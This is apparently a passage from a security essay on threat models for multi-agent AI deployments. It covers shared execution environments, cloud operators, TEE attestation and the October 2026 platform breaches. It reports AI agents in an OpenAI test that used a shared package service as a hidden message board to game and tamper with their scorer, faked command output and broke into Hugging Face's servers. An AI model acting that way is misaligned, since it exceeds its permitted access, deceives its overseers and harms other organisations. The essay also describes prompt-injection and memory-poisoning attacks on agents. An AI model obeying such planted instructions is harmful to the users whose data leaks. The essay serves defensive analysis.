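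None of the Strasbourg attackers tries to stop the film from being finished, so a threat model built on their goals would miss these attacks. Keeping a separate cooldown record for each customer's rate-limit errors largely solves the problem. In tests after the services had recovered, LiteLLM's ordinary rules diverted 54 of 60 requests to a backup, while separate records diverted none. But each customer then has to discover a real overload independently, so with 64 customers, requests to the overloaded services rose from 15 to 209.

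All of these tests ran on the researchers' own systems, so they don't show how often such interruptions happen at commercial gateways, which may use different settings.

### One execution environment for several agents

Dialogflow CX is Google's service for building customer-service chatbots. Developers can add their own Python code to a bot in sections called Code Blocks. The security company Varonis found a flaw, which it named Rogue Agent, that let someone who could edit one bot take control of others. Axios reported the flaw in July in *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026).

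SecurityWeek explains that all the bots in a Google customer project ran their Code Blocks in the same execution environment. Its file system was writable, and the code had enough privileges to change system files. An attacker with permission to edit one bot could therefore replace a file that the others also used. The attacker's code would then run when customers talked to any of those bots.

The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026) reports that an attacker could have read live conversations and made the bots ask users for their passwords. The attack needed only one permission. An administrator could restrict that permission to a single bot, but this limited only which bot a person could edit, not what the edited bot's code could reach.

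The flaw affected only bots in projects that used Code Blocks, and an outsider without editing rights couldn't exploit it directly. Varonis tested it only in its own Google Cloud environment. Google fixed it in June 2026, and nobody is known to have used it in an attack, according to Rescana's *Rogue Agent Vulnerability in Google Dialogflow CX Playbooks Exposes AI Agents*.

Prompt-injection defences would not have helped, because the attacker didn't have to fool a model. Customers couldn't repair the environment, because Google managed it. The Hacker News recommends that customers check who can edit their bots and whether they have approved every Code Block.

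### Whether one customer's agents are co-located

Co-location depends on who takes part in a workflow, and one customer can run several workflows. An attacker who controls one bot in a Dialogflow project can therefore be co-located with the others, even though all the bots belong to the same customer.

Suppose the effects company works for two rival studios and runs an agent for each in the same project. The second studio's agent has no part in the first studio's film. If somebody hijacks that agent and uses the shared environment to reach the first studio's agent, the attack comes from outside the first studio's workflow and through its infrastructure. The hijacked agent is then a co-located attacker for the first studio and a malicious agent for the second. If both agents work on the same film, the hijacked one is a malicious agent that can attack the other through the environment as well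 as through its messages.

A company can reasonably trust two of its own agents equally and run them together if they handle the same data for the same people. Separating them would mean more setup and less reuse of cached text. Equal trust makes much less sense for a payroll agent and a bot that answers the public, even if the company controls both, because anyone can write to the bot and try to hijack it.

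The provider usually can't draw this boundary because it sees only one account. Sun and Xiao recommend that whoever knows the boundary send the model server a separate label for each group that needs its own cache. vLLM, a widely used model server, already accepts such labels. On an agent platform, the effects company could use a separate project for each studio. Dialogflow bots shared an environment only within a project, so separate projects should have stopped a hijacked bot in one studio's project from reaching the other studio's project.

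## The cloud operator and the platform underneath

Separate projects keep the effects company's two studios apart, but Google runs the machines beneath both. An infrastructure operator is whoever has administrative control of the machines or platform that a workflow runs on. The operator controls the isolation that a co-located attacker has to get past.

The operator is far more dangerous than a neighbouring customer on the same machine because it controls the hypervisor. In L1TF Reloaded, a neighbour leaked about one byte per second and needed half a day to steal a key. An operator can tell the hypervisor to copy a virtual machine's whole memory in minutes at most, without exploiting a flaw. Forough and colleagues add that an operator can change unprotected memory, intercept unencrypted traffic, copy storage and decide when each customer's programs run.

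Even if the operating company is honest, a rogue employee or an intruder with an administrator's password has the same powers as the company. A workflow can also have several operators. For example, the colour company's agent might run on a start-up's platform, which rents machines from a cloud provider and sends requests to a model on someone else's servers.

### The price of trusting nobody

Miller and colleagues decided to trust the cloud provider and the contractors after working out in an appendix what the alternatives would cost.

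If the studio and the colour company don't trust each other, the studio can't send its film to the colour company, and the colour company can't send its software to the studio. Giving both to a third company doesn't solve the problem, because that company could leak them. The contractors also can't work without seeing the film, because effects artists have to check how their effects look in it.

The appendix first proposes a Box of Trust, a sealed computer in the contractor's office with its own screens and input devices. The studio loads the film and the contractor loads its tools. Artists see the film only on the box's screens, the studio never receives the tools, and the box destroys its keys and data if anyone tampers with it. The two companies then trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of each other. However, someone has to verify that the contractor's software can't leak the film,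 and Miller and colleagues describe this verification as an open research problem. The contractor also can't choose its own equipment, and a box powerful enough to render effects might be unrealistically expensive.

A cheaper version uses small boxes and does the heavy computing in a cloud. To hide the work from the cloud, the boxes split the film and the contractor's operations into pieces and spread them over many machines. Smaller pieces reveal less but slow the work down. Miller and colleagues say that the companies would have to trust both the program that distributes the pieces and at least two thirds of the machines. They take that fraction from the Byzantine Generals Problem, a classic puzzle about how computers can agree when some of them send false messages.

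Two thirds seems to be the wrong test for secrecy. It stops dishonest machines from disrupting an agreement, but they don't need anyone's agreement to pool the footage they receive. If a third of the machines are dishonest and the boxes assign pieces at random, the dishonest ones get about a third of the film on the first pass. Artists also revise their shots. If each revision goes to freshly chosen machines, the chance that a dishonest machine sees a given piece at least once in n revisions is:

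P(seen) = 1 − (2/3)ⁿ

After five revisions, the loss is 87%. Always sending a piece to the same machine would keep the loss at a third of the film, which is still a lot.

The last option is fully homomorphic encryption, which would keep the film encrypted throughout. Forough and colleagues estimate that such cryptographic methods make computing 100 to 10,000 times slower. At that rate, a one-hour rendering job would take from about four days to more than a year. This encryption doesn't hide the contractor's operations, so the boxes would still have to split them up.

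A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the host's own software can't read, can now hold an AI agent and its model. Newer processors from Intel and AMD can protect an entire virtual machine, and Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to data in a GPU. Miller and colleagues conclude that removing trust is "not efficient and even unrealistic", which was a fair judgement in 2020. Their example of a TEE was Intel's SGX, which gave a program about 93 MiB of usable memory, enough for fewer than four uncompressed 4K frames even with no software loaded.

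### How a protected machine earns the studio's keys

A confidential virtual machine runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts the machine's memory and blocks the hypervisor from accessing it. The studio can't tell remotely whether it has a confidential virtual machine or an ordinary one whose operator is lying, so it needs attestation as evidence.

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe Omega, a system that runs AI agents in confidential virtual machines. If the colour company's agent ran on Omega, the studio could check it roughly as follows:

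1. **Measure the code.** As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the first program it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes. That program then measures the next one, and so on up to the software that manages the agents.
2. **Ask for proof.** The studio sends a random number, so that the operator can't answer with an old report.
3. **Sign the report.** The protected machine creates a fresh pair of keys. The processor signs a report containing the measurement of the first program, the studio's random number, a hash of the new public key and a hash of the GPU's own attestation report. The machine sends this with the later measurements.
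4. **Check the report.** The studio verifies the signature and compares the measurements with those of software it has approved.
5. **Release the secrets.** The studio uses the new public key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, then sends the brief and the key to the footage.

Without the hash of the public key, the operator could pass on a genuine report, substitute its own public key and read everything the studio sent.

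An agent's behaviour also depends on its model, fine-tuning and policy, so Omega measures those too. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, so repeating all of this for every task would be slow. Omega can reuse those results and measure only each task's input and output, which takes about 0.2 seconds.

### Many agents in one protected machine

Omega puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and separates them inside it. It avoids the more obvious design of giving each agent its own because Bodea and colleagues found that each machine took about 18 seconds to start, and because AMD's hardware limits a server to roughly 500.

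In Omega, a small monitor has the highest privilege, the software that manages the agents has the next highest, and the agents and the model have the lowest. Agents have no network connection of their own and have to go through the management software, which checks each tool call and message against a policy and records it in a log that reveals tampering. Omega enforces its policies with Open Policy Agent, the policy engine that the film chain also used. Omega is quite close to the film chain with TEEs added, an extension that Miller and colleagues left for future work.

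Bodea and colleagues compared Omega with three other ways of running agents. The agents used a small Llama model to do web tasks such as shopping and managing accounts.

| Compared with | Omega's time per turn | Omega's start-up time | Omega's memory use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | 36% longer | 3.3 times as long | 1.54 GiB more |
| Ordinary virtual machines | 7% longer | 65 times shorter | About 18% as much |
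| One confidential virtual machine per agent | 5% to 20% shorter | 181 times shorter | About 9% as much |

The times do not include attestation. A 36% delay would annoy someone chatting with an agent, but a studio could easily accept it for an agent that handles an unreleased film.

A bigger caveat is that the prototype ran without the three privilege levels or the measured start-up. Bodea and colleagues estimate, from the time it takes to switch between levels, that the levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time, which is plausible because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. But the levels are also meant to stop a hostile agent from tampering with the policy engine, and nobody has yet attacked a working version of them. The attestation procedure has better support, because Bodea and colleagues used a proof-checking program to verify that a user who accepts a report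 has a secure connection to a genuine copy of Omega, assuming that the hardware signs its reports correctly.

They also tried five kinds of attack that planted instructions telling the agent to do things such as email out secret keys or buy an item twice. The attacks worked 98% of the time without a policy and never with one, although one kind failed only because the policy asked the user to approve each payment. The researchers wrote each policy for the attack it faced, so the result has the same limit as Rajagopalan and Rao's tests of their checkpoints. Even with the policies, the attacks made GPT-OSS-120B less accurate. It chose the correct tool call 99% of the time normally, 71% under attack without the policies and 81% under attack with them.

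### Which attackers a TEE stops

Forough and colleagues compare what TEEs can and can't do about each class of attacker. In the terms used for the film chain, their comparison comes to this:

| Attacker | What a TEE helps with | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| External attacker | Keeps what the agent has read hidden from the infrastructure | Hostile text that the agent obeys |
| Co-located attacker | Blocks direct reading of memory | Caches, timing and other side channels |
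| Infrastructure operator | Hides data, model weights and credentials, and reveals altered code | Shutdowns, and anything that leaves the TEE |
| Malicious agent | Proves which agent sent a message | False statements by a correctly identified agent |

The operator's row has the largest gains because TEEs are designed for that attacker. They do little to stop a stranger who hides an instruction in a reference photo. If the colour company's agent follows the instruction and sends the stranger the final scene, the TEE still hides the scene from Google, and the attestation report is still accurate because the approved software is running. EchoLeak would have worked just as well against a Copilot inside a TEE, since the attack didn't require access to Microsoft's machines.

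A TEE therefore can't replace an egress policy, but it can protect one. If the studio's attestation covers the software that enforces the policy, the operator can't switch that software off without the studio noticing.

### What the operator can still do

Encrypting a workload's memory does not hide its patterns of cache use, timing and memory requests, so the operator can still study them from outside. The operator is better placed to do this than a neighbouring tenant because it chooses what else runs on the host and when.

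**Opening the server.** Forough and colleagues and Bodea and colleagues both exclude physical attacks from what they defend against, which is awkward because the operator owns the building. In October 2025, university researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which they put a device between a server's processor and its memory and recovered keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a key could produce a valid report for an unprotected machine, and the studio would send the film to that machine. With a TEE, the studio still has to trust the chip maker and the people who can open a server unnoticed, but that is a smaller group than everyone who can administer the hypervisor.

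The operator can refuse service by slowing a protected machine, delaying its attestation or turning it off. It can also replace an agent's stored memory with an older copy, perhaps one from before the studio corrected a mistake. Encryption doesn't reveal the swap, because the old copy is genuine. Omega numbers each entry with a counter that only goes up, so it can detect an outdated one. No such technique can make an operator keep a machine running, so a studio with a deadline needs a second provider.

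**Approved software can still have a flaw.** A measurement shows which program is running, but not whether that program is secure. The version of Docker Sandboxes that could send a developer's key to the wrong server would have matched its approved hash. The same applies to a model that somebody poisoned during training.

### The October 2026 breaches

The Strasbourg assumption of an honest operator was severely tested in October 2026, when a series of attackers broke into companies that host software and models for AI developers. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026), of the security company Wiz, counted at least nine such companies by October 30 and added three more by November 3. WorkOS, which is not on their list, had also disclosed a breach by November 4 (Arghire, 2026, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*),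 which brings the total to at least 13.

Read and McCarthy found no single flaw or supplier that connects the breaches. Six of the companies had given some indication of the cause:

| Company | Disclosed cause |
|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | Stolen credentials |
| Zeabur | Stolen credentials |
| Lightning AI | Stolen credentials |
| OpenCode | An old system |
| Railway | A flaw in the servers that build customers' software |
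| Warp | A supplier |

The attackers searched for environment variables, which are settings that customers store on a platform so that their programs can log in to other services. They particularly wanted keys to AI models. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that OpenCode may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of its users. The Zeabur breach exposed 321,810 accounts (Lojo, *Zeabur Breach Exposes 321,810 Accounts*, 2026), and Zeabur decided to close down.

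### Inside Railway

Railway builds and runs applications for its customers. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how an attacker got from one customer's build to other customers' secrets.

At the time, several customers' builds could share a virtual machine. At 07:28 UTC on October 20, an attacker used an unknown flaw to read some files outside their own build. One file held a credential that the build servers used to reach Railway's internal systems. Railway had intended the credential only for build work, but an internal program that scheduled builds accepted its holder as a trusted client. That program's records contained variables from other builds. The credential also let the attacker download Railway's own source code, which made it much easier to find further weaknesses.

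An alert reached an engineer at 13:58, six and a half hours after the first intrusion. Railway replaced the credential at 17:28 and believed it had contained the attack, but it did not know that the attacker had the source code. The attacker found a second way in, and Railway did not remove them until 09:24 the next morning. By then the attacker had obtained and decrypted variables from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000.

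Railway had stored those variables encrypted, as Cooper (2026) told customers on October 21 in *Security Disclosure*. Encryption protects against disk theft but much less against someone inside the platform, because the platform must be able to decrypt the variables to pass them to customers' programs.

### An operator with an operator

Fireworks AI runs models for other companies. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) summarises the company's November 9 bulletin on security breaches. In the first breach, on October 6, attackers used stolen internal credentials to read secrets that a few customers had stored for model evaluation jobs.

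Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that in the second breach, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's development machines, then used it to reach those machines on October 24. Fireworks was itself a customer of another operator, so its own customers also depended on that operator's security, though they may never have heard of it.

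The attackers obtained billing records, parts of customers' datasets and unfinished model weights. Fireworks, which does not keep live requests to its models by default, found no evidence that the attackers had seen any. However, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces leaked. Notion had used Fireworks to classify how its customers used AI, so the transcripts may have come from stored datasets. In that case, deleting each dataset as soon as the job that used it was done would have limited the loss.

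Two other customers lost data that was not on Fireworks's systems. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how an attacker used Fireworks's valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts didn't go off, presumably because the login looked normal. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Those records contained more credentials, which led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace cache.

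### What the thieves did with the keys

Read and McCarthy tracked two keys that belonged to large organisations and came from one of the breached platforms. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested both in a one-minute sweep of stolen keys from several organisations. The tester first tried Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then Claude Opus 5.5, which worked. For the next few days, someone made only 14 to 120 calls a day with each key, apparently to check that it was still valid.

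Four days after the test, the thieves began using one key heavily. Over 30 hours, they made about 800,000 calls, or more than seven per second, and about 90% succeeded. The key allowed requests to any region, so the thieves could spread the calls across regions and rarely hit a rate limit. The calls stopped only when the key stopped working.

According to Greig, Google and its security company Mandiant have seen similar thefts cost a victim more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million before the victim revoked access. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent AI charges* (2026) puts the unauthorised AI use for Railway's customers at about $740,000. Cooper and colleagues believe the attacker meant to sell the keys to resellers, whose customers would use them for distillation (training one model on another's answers).

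### Whether the operators were honest

None of these accounts describes an operator stealing from its customers. As far as anyone knows, the companies were honest, as Miller and colleagues assumed. The companies' honesty didn't protect the customers, because trusting an operator also means trusting whoever breaks into it. An intruder doesn't follow the agreed procedure, and can read whatever the operator's systems can read.

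The breaches are weaker evidence about Google or Amazon, which have far larger security teams than most of the companies on Wiz's list. But a studio that carefully chooses Google may still have a contractor whose agent runs on a start-up's platform. It seems safer to assume that every operator means well but may lose control of its systems.

TEEs would have helped with part of this. If a customer's keys had gone only to attested software in a TEE, an intruder with Railway's build credential might have found only encrypted text in the scheduler's records. But Railway's own software was flawed in accepting that credential, and software can pass attestation despite such a flaw. If the program inside the TEE had accepted the same credential, it would have released the secrets to the intruder.

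Simpler limits on the keys would have prevented much of the misuse in the two cases that Wiz followed. Before the theft, both keys had been used heavily from the platform's own servers, while the thieves used them from home internet connections and other hosting companies. Accepting the keys only from the platform's addresses would have blocked the thieves' calls. Replacing the keys every day would have made the stolen copies useless three days before the 800,000 calls began, though it would not have prevented the test within 30 minutes.

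## Attackers who change position

The Railway attacker began as a customer running a build, then held a credential meant for Railway's own servers, and ended up with the keys to other customers' accounts. It is hard to say which class that attacker belongs to. This is a problem for the whole Strasbourg scheme, and the objection goes like this:

1. The scheme assigns attackers to classes by their position.
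2. An outsider can take over an AI agent, and an AI agent can go beyond its task without an outsider's help.
3. One attacker can therefore hold several positions within an hour.
4. If an attacker's class can change within an hour, the classes fail.

Premise 2 is well supported. EchoLeak is an example of a takeover. On agents that go beyond their task, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has recorded 44 cases of agents from leading AI companies going against their users' wishes, escaping from a test or making up results. Premise 3 also seems right, because software can move between systems in seconds.

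The last step of the argument is the weak one. An attacker who moves from outside a workflow to inside it changes class, but the two classes are still different, and the studio still needs different defences against each.

The objection applies more strongly to how Miller and colleagues use the classes. They consider each attacker separately, and conclude that an external attacker "cannot" breach the system and that a malicious agent "cannot" leak from it. A system could withstand each attacker alone and still fail against someone who starts as one and becomes the other. For example, a neighbour who steals a proxy's key from a shared host can pose as one of the film companies. Neither conclusion covers an outsider with a valid certificate.

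### Positions as states on a path

One response is to treat an attacker's position as a temporary state and an attack as a path through several states. The defender draws each state as a point and each way of moving between states as an arrow, then puts a defence on every arrow.

In the film chain, a stranger who hijacks an effects agent moves from outside the workflow to inside it. From there, the stranger can reach the other effects agents through their shared kernel, or the sound company's agent by sending it a false note. If only the sound agent can upload to an outside site, every attack that takes the film out over the network ends with an upload by that agent, so the studio can block all of these attacks by requiring its own confirmation for each upload.

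In graph theory, a cut is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no path from the start to the target. If the defences cover every arrow in a cut and they work, the defender doesn't have to predict which path an attacker will take.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, divided an attack on a team of agents into four steps. The attacker works out how the application is organised, discovers the agents in it, delivers hostile text to them and triggers it. Unit 42 tested such attacks on a sample application from an Amazon workshop, which had one supervising agent and three others. Amazon's built-in filter for prompt attacks stopped every attack in this test, but it may miss others, which is a reason to have a defence at each step.

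If an attacker has to pass k defences and gets past them with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, and the defences fail independently, then:

P(the attack succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Three defences that each stop 90% of attempts would together let through one attempt in 1,000. But if one key opens all three, an attacker who has stolen it gets through every time. Defences on different arrows protect much less when they depend on the same credential or software.

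### One public agent and all its neighbours

Amazon's AgentCore gives every agent its own small virtual machine, so a hijacked agent should have trouble reaching the others. On October 8, 2026, Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents, published AgentCorruption, a way around this isolation. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the researchers built a simple agent on the platform and, by asking in a chat, got it to fetch its own temporary credentials and send them to an outside server.

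AgentCore issues these credentials so that an agent can use other Amazon services, but they also worked on the researchers' own computer. The access they gave depended on the agent's role, meaning its set of permissions. The default role covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, not just the one it was attached to.

| The attacker's state | What the attacker could reach | What could stop the next step |
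|---|---|---|
| Chats with a public agent | The agent's answers | Keeping the agent from handing over its credentials |
| Has the agent's credentials | Other agents' source code, private conversations and stored keys | A role limited to one agent |
| Has altered other agents' memory | Those agents' later conversations with their users | Checking the memory, or restoring an older copy |

Zenity Labs' *Security Research* describes the first agent's identity and software image as "the foothold for everything that follows". The attack relied on the agents' permissions, and nobody escaped from a virtual machine. A customer who had given each agent its own narrow role would have lost only the public agent.

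The memory step is the most worrying. The researchers planted instructions in memory for other agents to fetch an attacker-controlled page before every answer and follow the instructions there. Cornelißen points out that poisoned memory stays in place, unlike stolen credentials, which expire after some hours. Agents could therefore keep following the attacker's instructions even after the company closed the original entry point and revoked the credentials.

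An attacker who uses an agent's credentials from a home computer doesn't fit any of the three classes well, because they have an insider's authority but no machine in the deployment. A state on the path should therefore record the attacker's credentials as well as their position. If the other agents in the account work for different clients, the public agent is also a co-located attacker in their workflows, as a hijacked Dialogflow bot could be.

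AWS, Amazon's cloud business, told reporters that the research described "expected and documented behavior", and it does not consider the finding a vulnerability. Zenity Labs' timeline fits awkwardly with that answer:

- **December 25, 2025:** Zenity Labs reports the access to credentials.
- **January 12, 2026:** It reports the overly broad default role.
- **February 14:** AWS makes the credentials harder to obtain from newly deployed agents.
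- **April 12:** AWS closes the December report as "informative".
- **June 22:** Zenity Labs finds the role's permissions unchanged.
- **September 29:** Zenity Labs finds that the role can no longer call other agents, read private conversations or open the store of secrets.

Unit 42 had found a similar problem in AgentCore's starter toolkit, which created a role that let any agent read or poison the memory of every other agent in the account. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, Unit 42 published the finding on April 8, and AWS replied that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system".

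AWS has a point, because its customers decide what their agents may do. But many customers will keep the default role, so it should be safe. Narrowing the role was also the more valuable of the two repairs, because it limits the damage however an attacker gets the credentials. The February change affected only one way of getting them.

Some defences detect an attacker's move from one position to another rather than block it. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* is a detection rule that looks for calls made with an agent's role that agents don't normally make. It ignores calls to AgentCore's own data services because agents make those all the time. It would probably detect an attacker who used a stolen role to open the store of secrets, but it might miss one who only read conversations or altered memories. The rule runs every five minutes, so an attacker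 would also have plenty of time to copy a key between runs.

### A colleague with a shared folder

*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi et al., 2026) studies an attacker who already works at the company. Suppose a banker's agent is preparing a confidential valuation. A colleague who has no part in the job can create files in a folder the agent uses, but can't see the banker's instructions or the client's protected information, or use the banker's email account. To do any of these things, the colleague has to get the agent to help.

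The benchmark turns 15 tasks in investment banking, law and management consulting into 180 attacks of six kinds. Each task comes with 115 to 328 files, plus email, calendar and chat. In the simplest kind, the colleague hides an instruction in a document or message. The colleague knows three or four keywords from the task, which people might mention in ordinary office conversation, and uses them to choose a filename the agent is likely to open. Other attacks use a background program that changes shared files while the agent works. In the last two kinds, the banker tells the agent to run a script without knowing that the colleague has replaced or supplied it.

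Yang and colleagues tested 12 models. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest overall attack success rate, at 8%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 at 20%. On average across the models, replaced scripts succeeded 81% to 84% of the time and supplied scripts 73%. Gemini 3.8 Flash did the legitimate work best, scoring 0.877 out of 1, but 33% of the attacks on it succeeded, so an agent could produce an excellent valuation for the banker and also give it to someone else.

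The high rates for scripts need careful interpretation because the user had asked the agent to run them, and a junior banker would probably also run a script on the boss's instructions. These rates show what happens when an agent trusts a user who is wrong, which is a different weakness from obeying a stranger's note.

For planted text, Yang and colleagues also record whether the agent ever read it. If every success requires the agent to have read it:

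P(success) = P(the agent reads the text) × P(the attack works once the agent has read it)

If an agent reads the attacker's text in 40% of runs and obeys it in half of those runs, the attack succeeds 20% of the time. The attack success rate is the same for an agent that always reads the text and obeys it 20% of the time. The first agent is more worrying, because its rate would rise to 50% if the attacker put the text where the agent always reads it. This applies the path idea on a small scale, separating an agent that resisted an attack from one that never encountered it.

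The colleague is a co-located attacker on the two-question grid. They are outside the workflow, because nobody gave them the client's data or part of the task, but they share the folder with it. This holds even though no processor or hypervisor is involved, so a threat model that lists only cloud hardware as shared infrastructure would miss the colleague. They differ from a stranger on the same cloud in that the company can discipline them.

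The colleague writes instructions to the folder, the agent follows them, and the valuation appears somewhere the colleague can open. Some of the benchmark's 24 attack goals use a shared folder or calendar as the destination, so the data never leaves the company and a firewall at the company's edge would not detect the attack. The company would have to limit who can write to the folders an agent reads and who can read the folders it writes to.

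The script attacks are harder to stop, because an authorised agent is running a script for an authorised user. The company could record a hash of every approved script and refuse to run one that has changed. That should stop a replaced script, but not one that was already malicious when somebody approved it.

Yang and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulated offices, and 15 tasks is a small base for 180 attacks. The scoring is fairly reliable, though, because fixed rules covered 94% of the safety assessments and a language model judged only the rest.

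### Inside OpenAI and outside Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without being hijacked by an outsider. OpenAI was using a set of tasks named ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran each attempt in a separate container, without the safety filters used in its public products. The containers had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package service.

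The package service connected runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that many runs used the same login for the service. On May 12, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and wrote their own. The shared login already let them read and write files, so they didn't have to break anything.

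On June 27, an alert led OpenAI's responders to an evaluation that was using the service as a message board and a route into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, the responders found that agents had taken administrative control of the service, and OpenAI shut down that copy. Testing resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had built a new message board in another copy.

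| Date | Boundary the agents crossed | Their position towards Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Between separate test runs | External |
| July 8–9 | From OpenAI's test environment to the internet | External |
| July 10–11 | Into Hugging Face users' accounts, with credentials exposed online | Co-located, as apparent customers of its platform |
| July 11 | From customers' accounts to production servers | Inside the platform |
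| July 11–12 | From those servers to the systems that manage them | Inside, with some of an operator's powers |

By July 13, the agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets at Hugging Face. They had full control of at least one production machine, administrator-level access to a connected cluster, and copies of four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrative control across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also used accounts and software belonging to other organisations.

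Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says that the company found no tampering with its public models, datasets or applications. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but not whose it was. It reported the matter to the police and other authorities, as it would any break-in. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21.

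These agents changed position, but they also held two positions at once. While they ran code on a Hugging Face server, they were still OpenAI's agents, working on a task from OpenAI. Any description of an attacker's path must therefore name the system it refers to. A diagram of OpenAI's system would show malicious agents leaving through the package service, while a diagram of Hugging Face's would show outsiders entering with customers' passwords. Agents in different test runs were also co-located with each other, because they shared infrastructure but not a task. The same group was external, co-located and internal in under a week, so premise 3 of the objection is possible.

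### What the independent investigators found

OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, study what the agents did and why. The researchers took no payment. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), which reports more than 70,000 messages between agents.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between July 7 and July 13 to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 50 had posted within a few hours of the first message. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

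Within four hours, the agents had a general way to cheat. They wrongly believed the automatic scorer would fail them for using it, so they spent much of their later effort making the cheating look legitimate. Greenblatt reports that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Other agents wanted the solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and computers for the group to share.

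This is good evidence about motives, because the investigators read the agents' private reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, but it covers much less than the whole incident. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier events in training, the later damage to OpenAI's own systems, and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. No one has independently checked OpenAI's account of those matters.

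### Two readings of "malicious"

On one reading, the agents were malicious, as an employee who did the same things would be. They used other people's credentials, took private data and kept control of another company's servers for days. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the output of a command, though the fakes the investigators saw were obvious tests. One agent submitted a malicious change to private code with a misleading description.

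OpenAI instead interprets the actions as "unintended" and a byproduct of trying to solve the test. A fair amount of evidence supports this. The agents' instructions were to attack software, and some of the test may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, there are 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in ways that OpenAI had not intended. The investigators also found that agents were only rarely motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

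OpenAI has an interest in the milder reading, but the facts behind it seem sound, and they affect what OpenAI should fix. In its preliminary experiments, giving the model the instructions and software of its Codex product cut attacks on systems outside the task to less than 1% of their former rate. This would be surprising if the agents had been set on harming Hugging Face. It suggests that better instructions, solvable tasks and different training would all help.

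In a threat model, the agents count as malicious on either reading, because the term doesn't require intent there. Hugging Face had to remove them from the same servers and replace the same credentials whatever they were trying to achieve. The second reading explains the agents' behaviour better but is hardly reassuring, because a company can guard against known enemies more easily than against any agent with a difficult task and a lot of time.

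### When attackers pool what they find

The path reply answers premise 4 because an attacker's class can change at every step and the defender can still use it to decide what to protect next. The reply worked well as a method of defence on AgentCore, where a role with fewer permissions would have blocked the path at an obvious point. The July incident exposes two weaknesses in it.

Defenders can only guard the paths between parts of a system that their diagram shows as arrows. OpenAI had separated the containers but had given the runs a service they could all write to. Its responders saw the message board in June and administrative control of the service in early July, but OpenAI says its detection and response leaders did not understand the significance of the messages at the time. A diagram with an arrow between runs might have made the June alert look like the first step of something larger.

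The formula for several defences also assumes that each attacker has to get past all of them alone. Suppose that an attack has k steps, that each of n agents has a chance p of completing any one step, and that every attempt is independent. If the agents work separately, each has to complete the whole path:

P(at least one agent succeeds) = 1 − (1 − pᵏ)ⁿ

If they share everything, the first agent to complete a step completes it for the rest:

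P(the group succeeds) = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)ᵏ

If 700 agents work separately and each has a 0.5% chance of completing each of four steps, the chance that at least one completes all four is about 1 in 2.3 million. If the agents share their progress, each step needs only one agent to succeed, and the chance rises to about 89%. The real gap would be smaller because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not independent. The agents in July did share in this way. One found 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board, where agents in other runs could use them.

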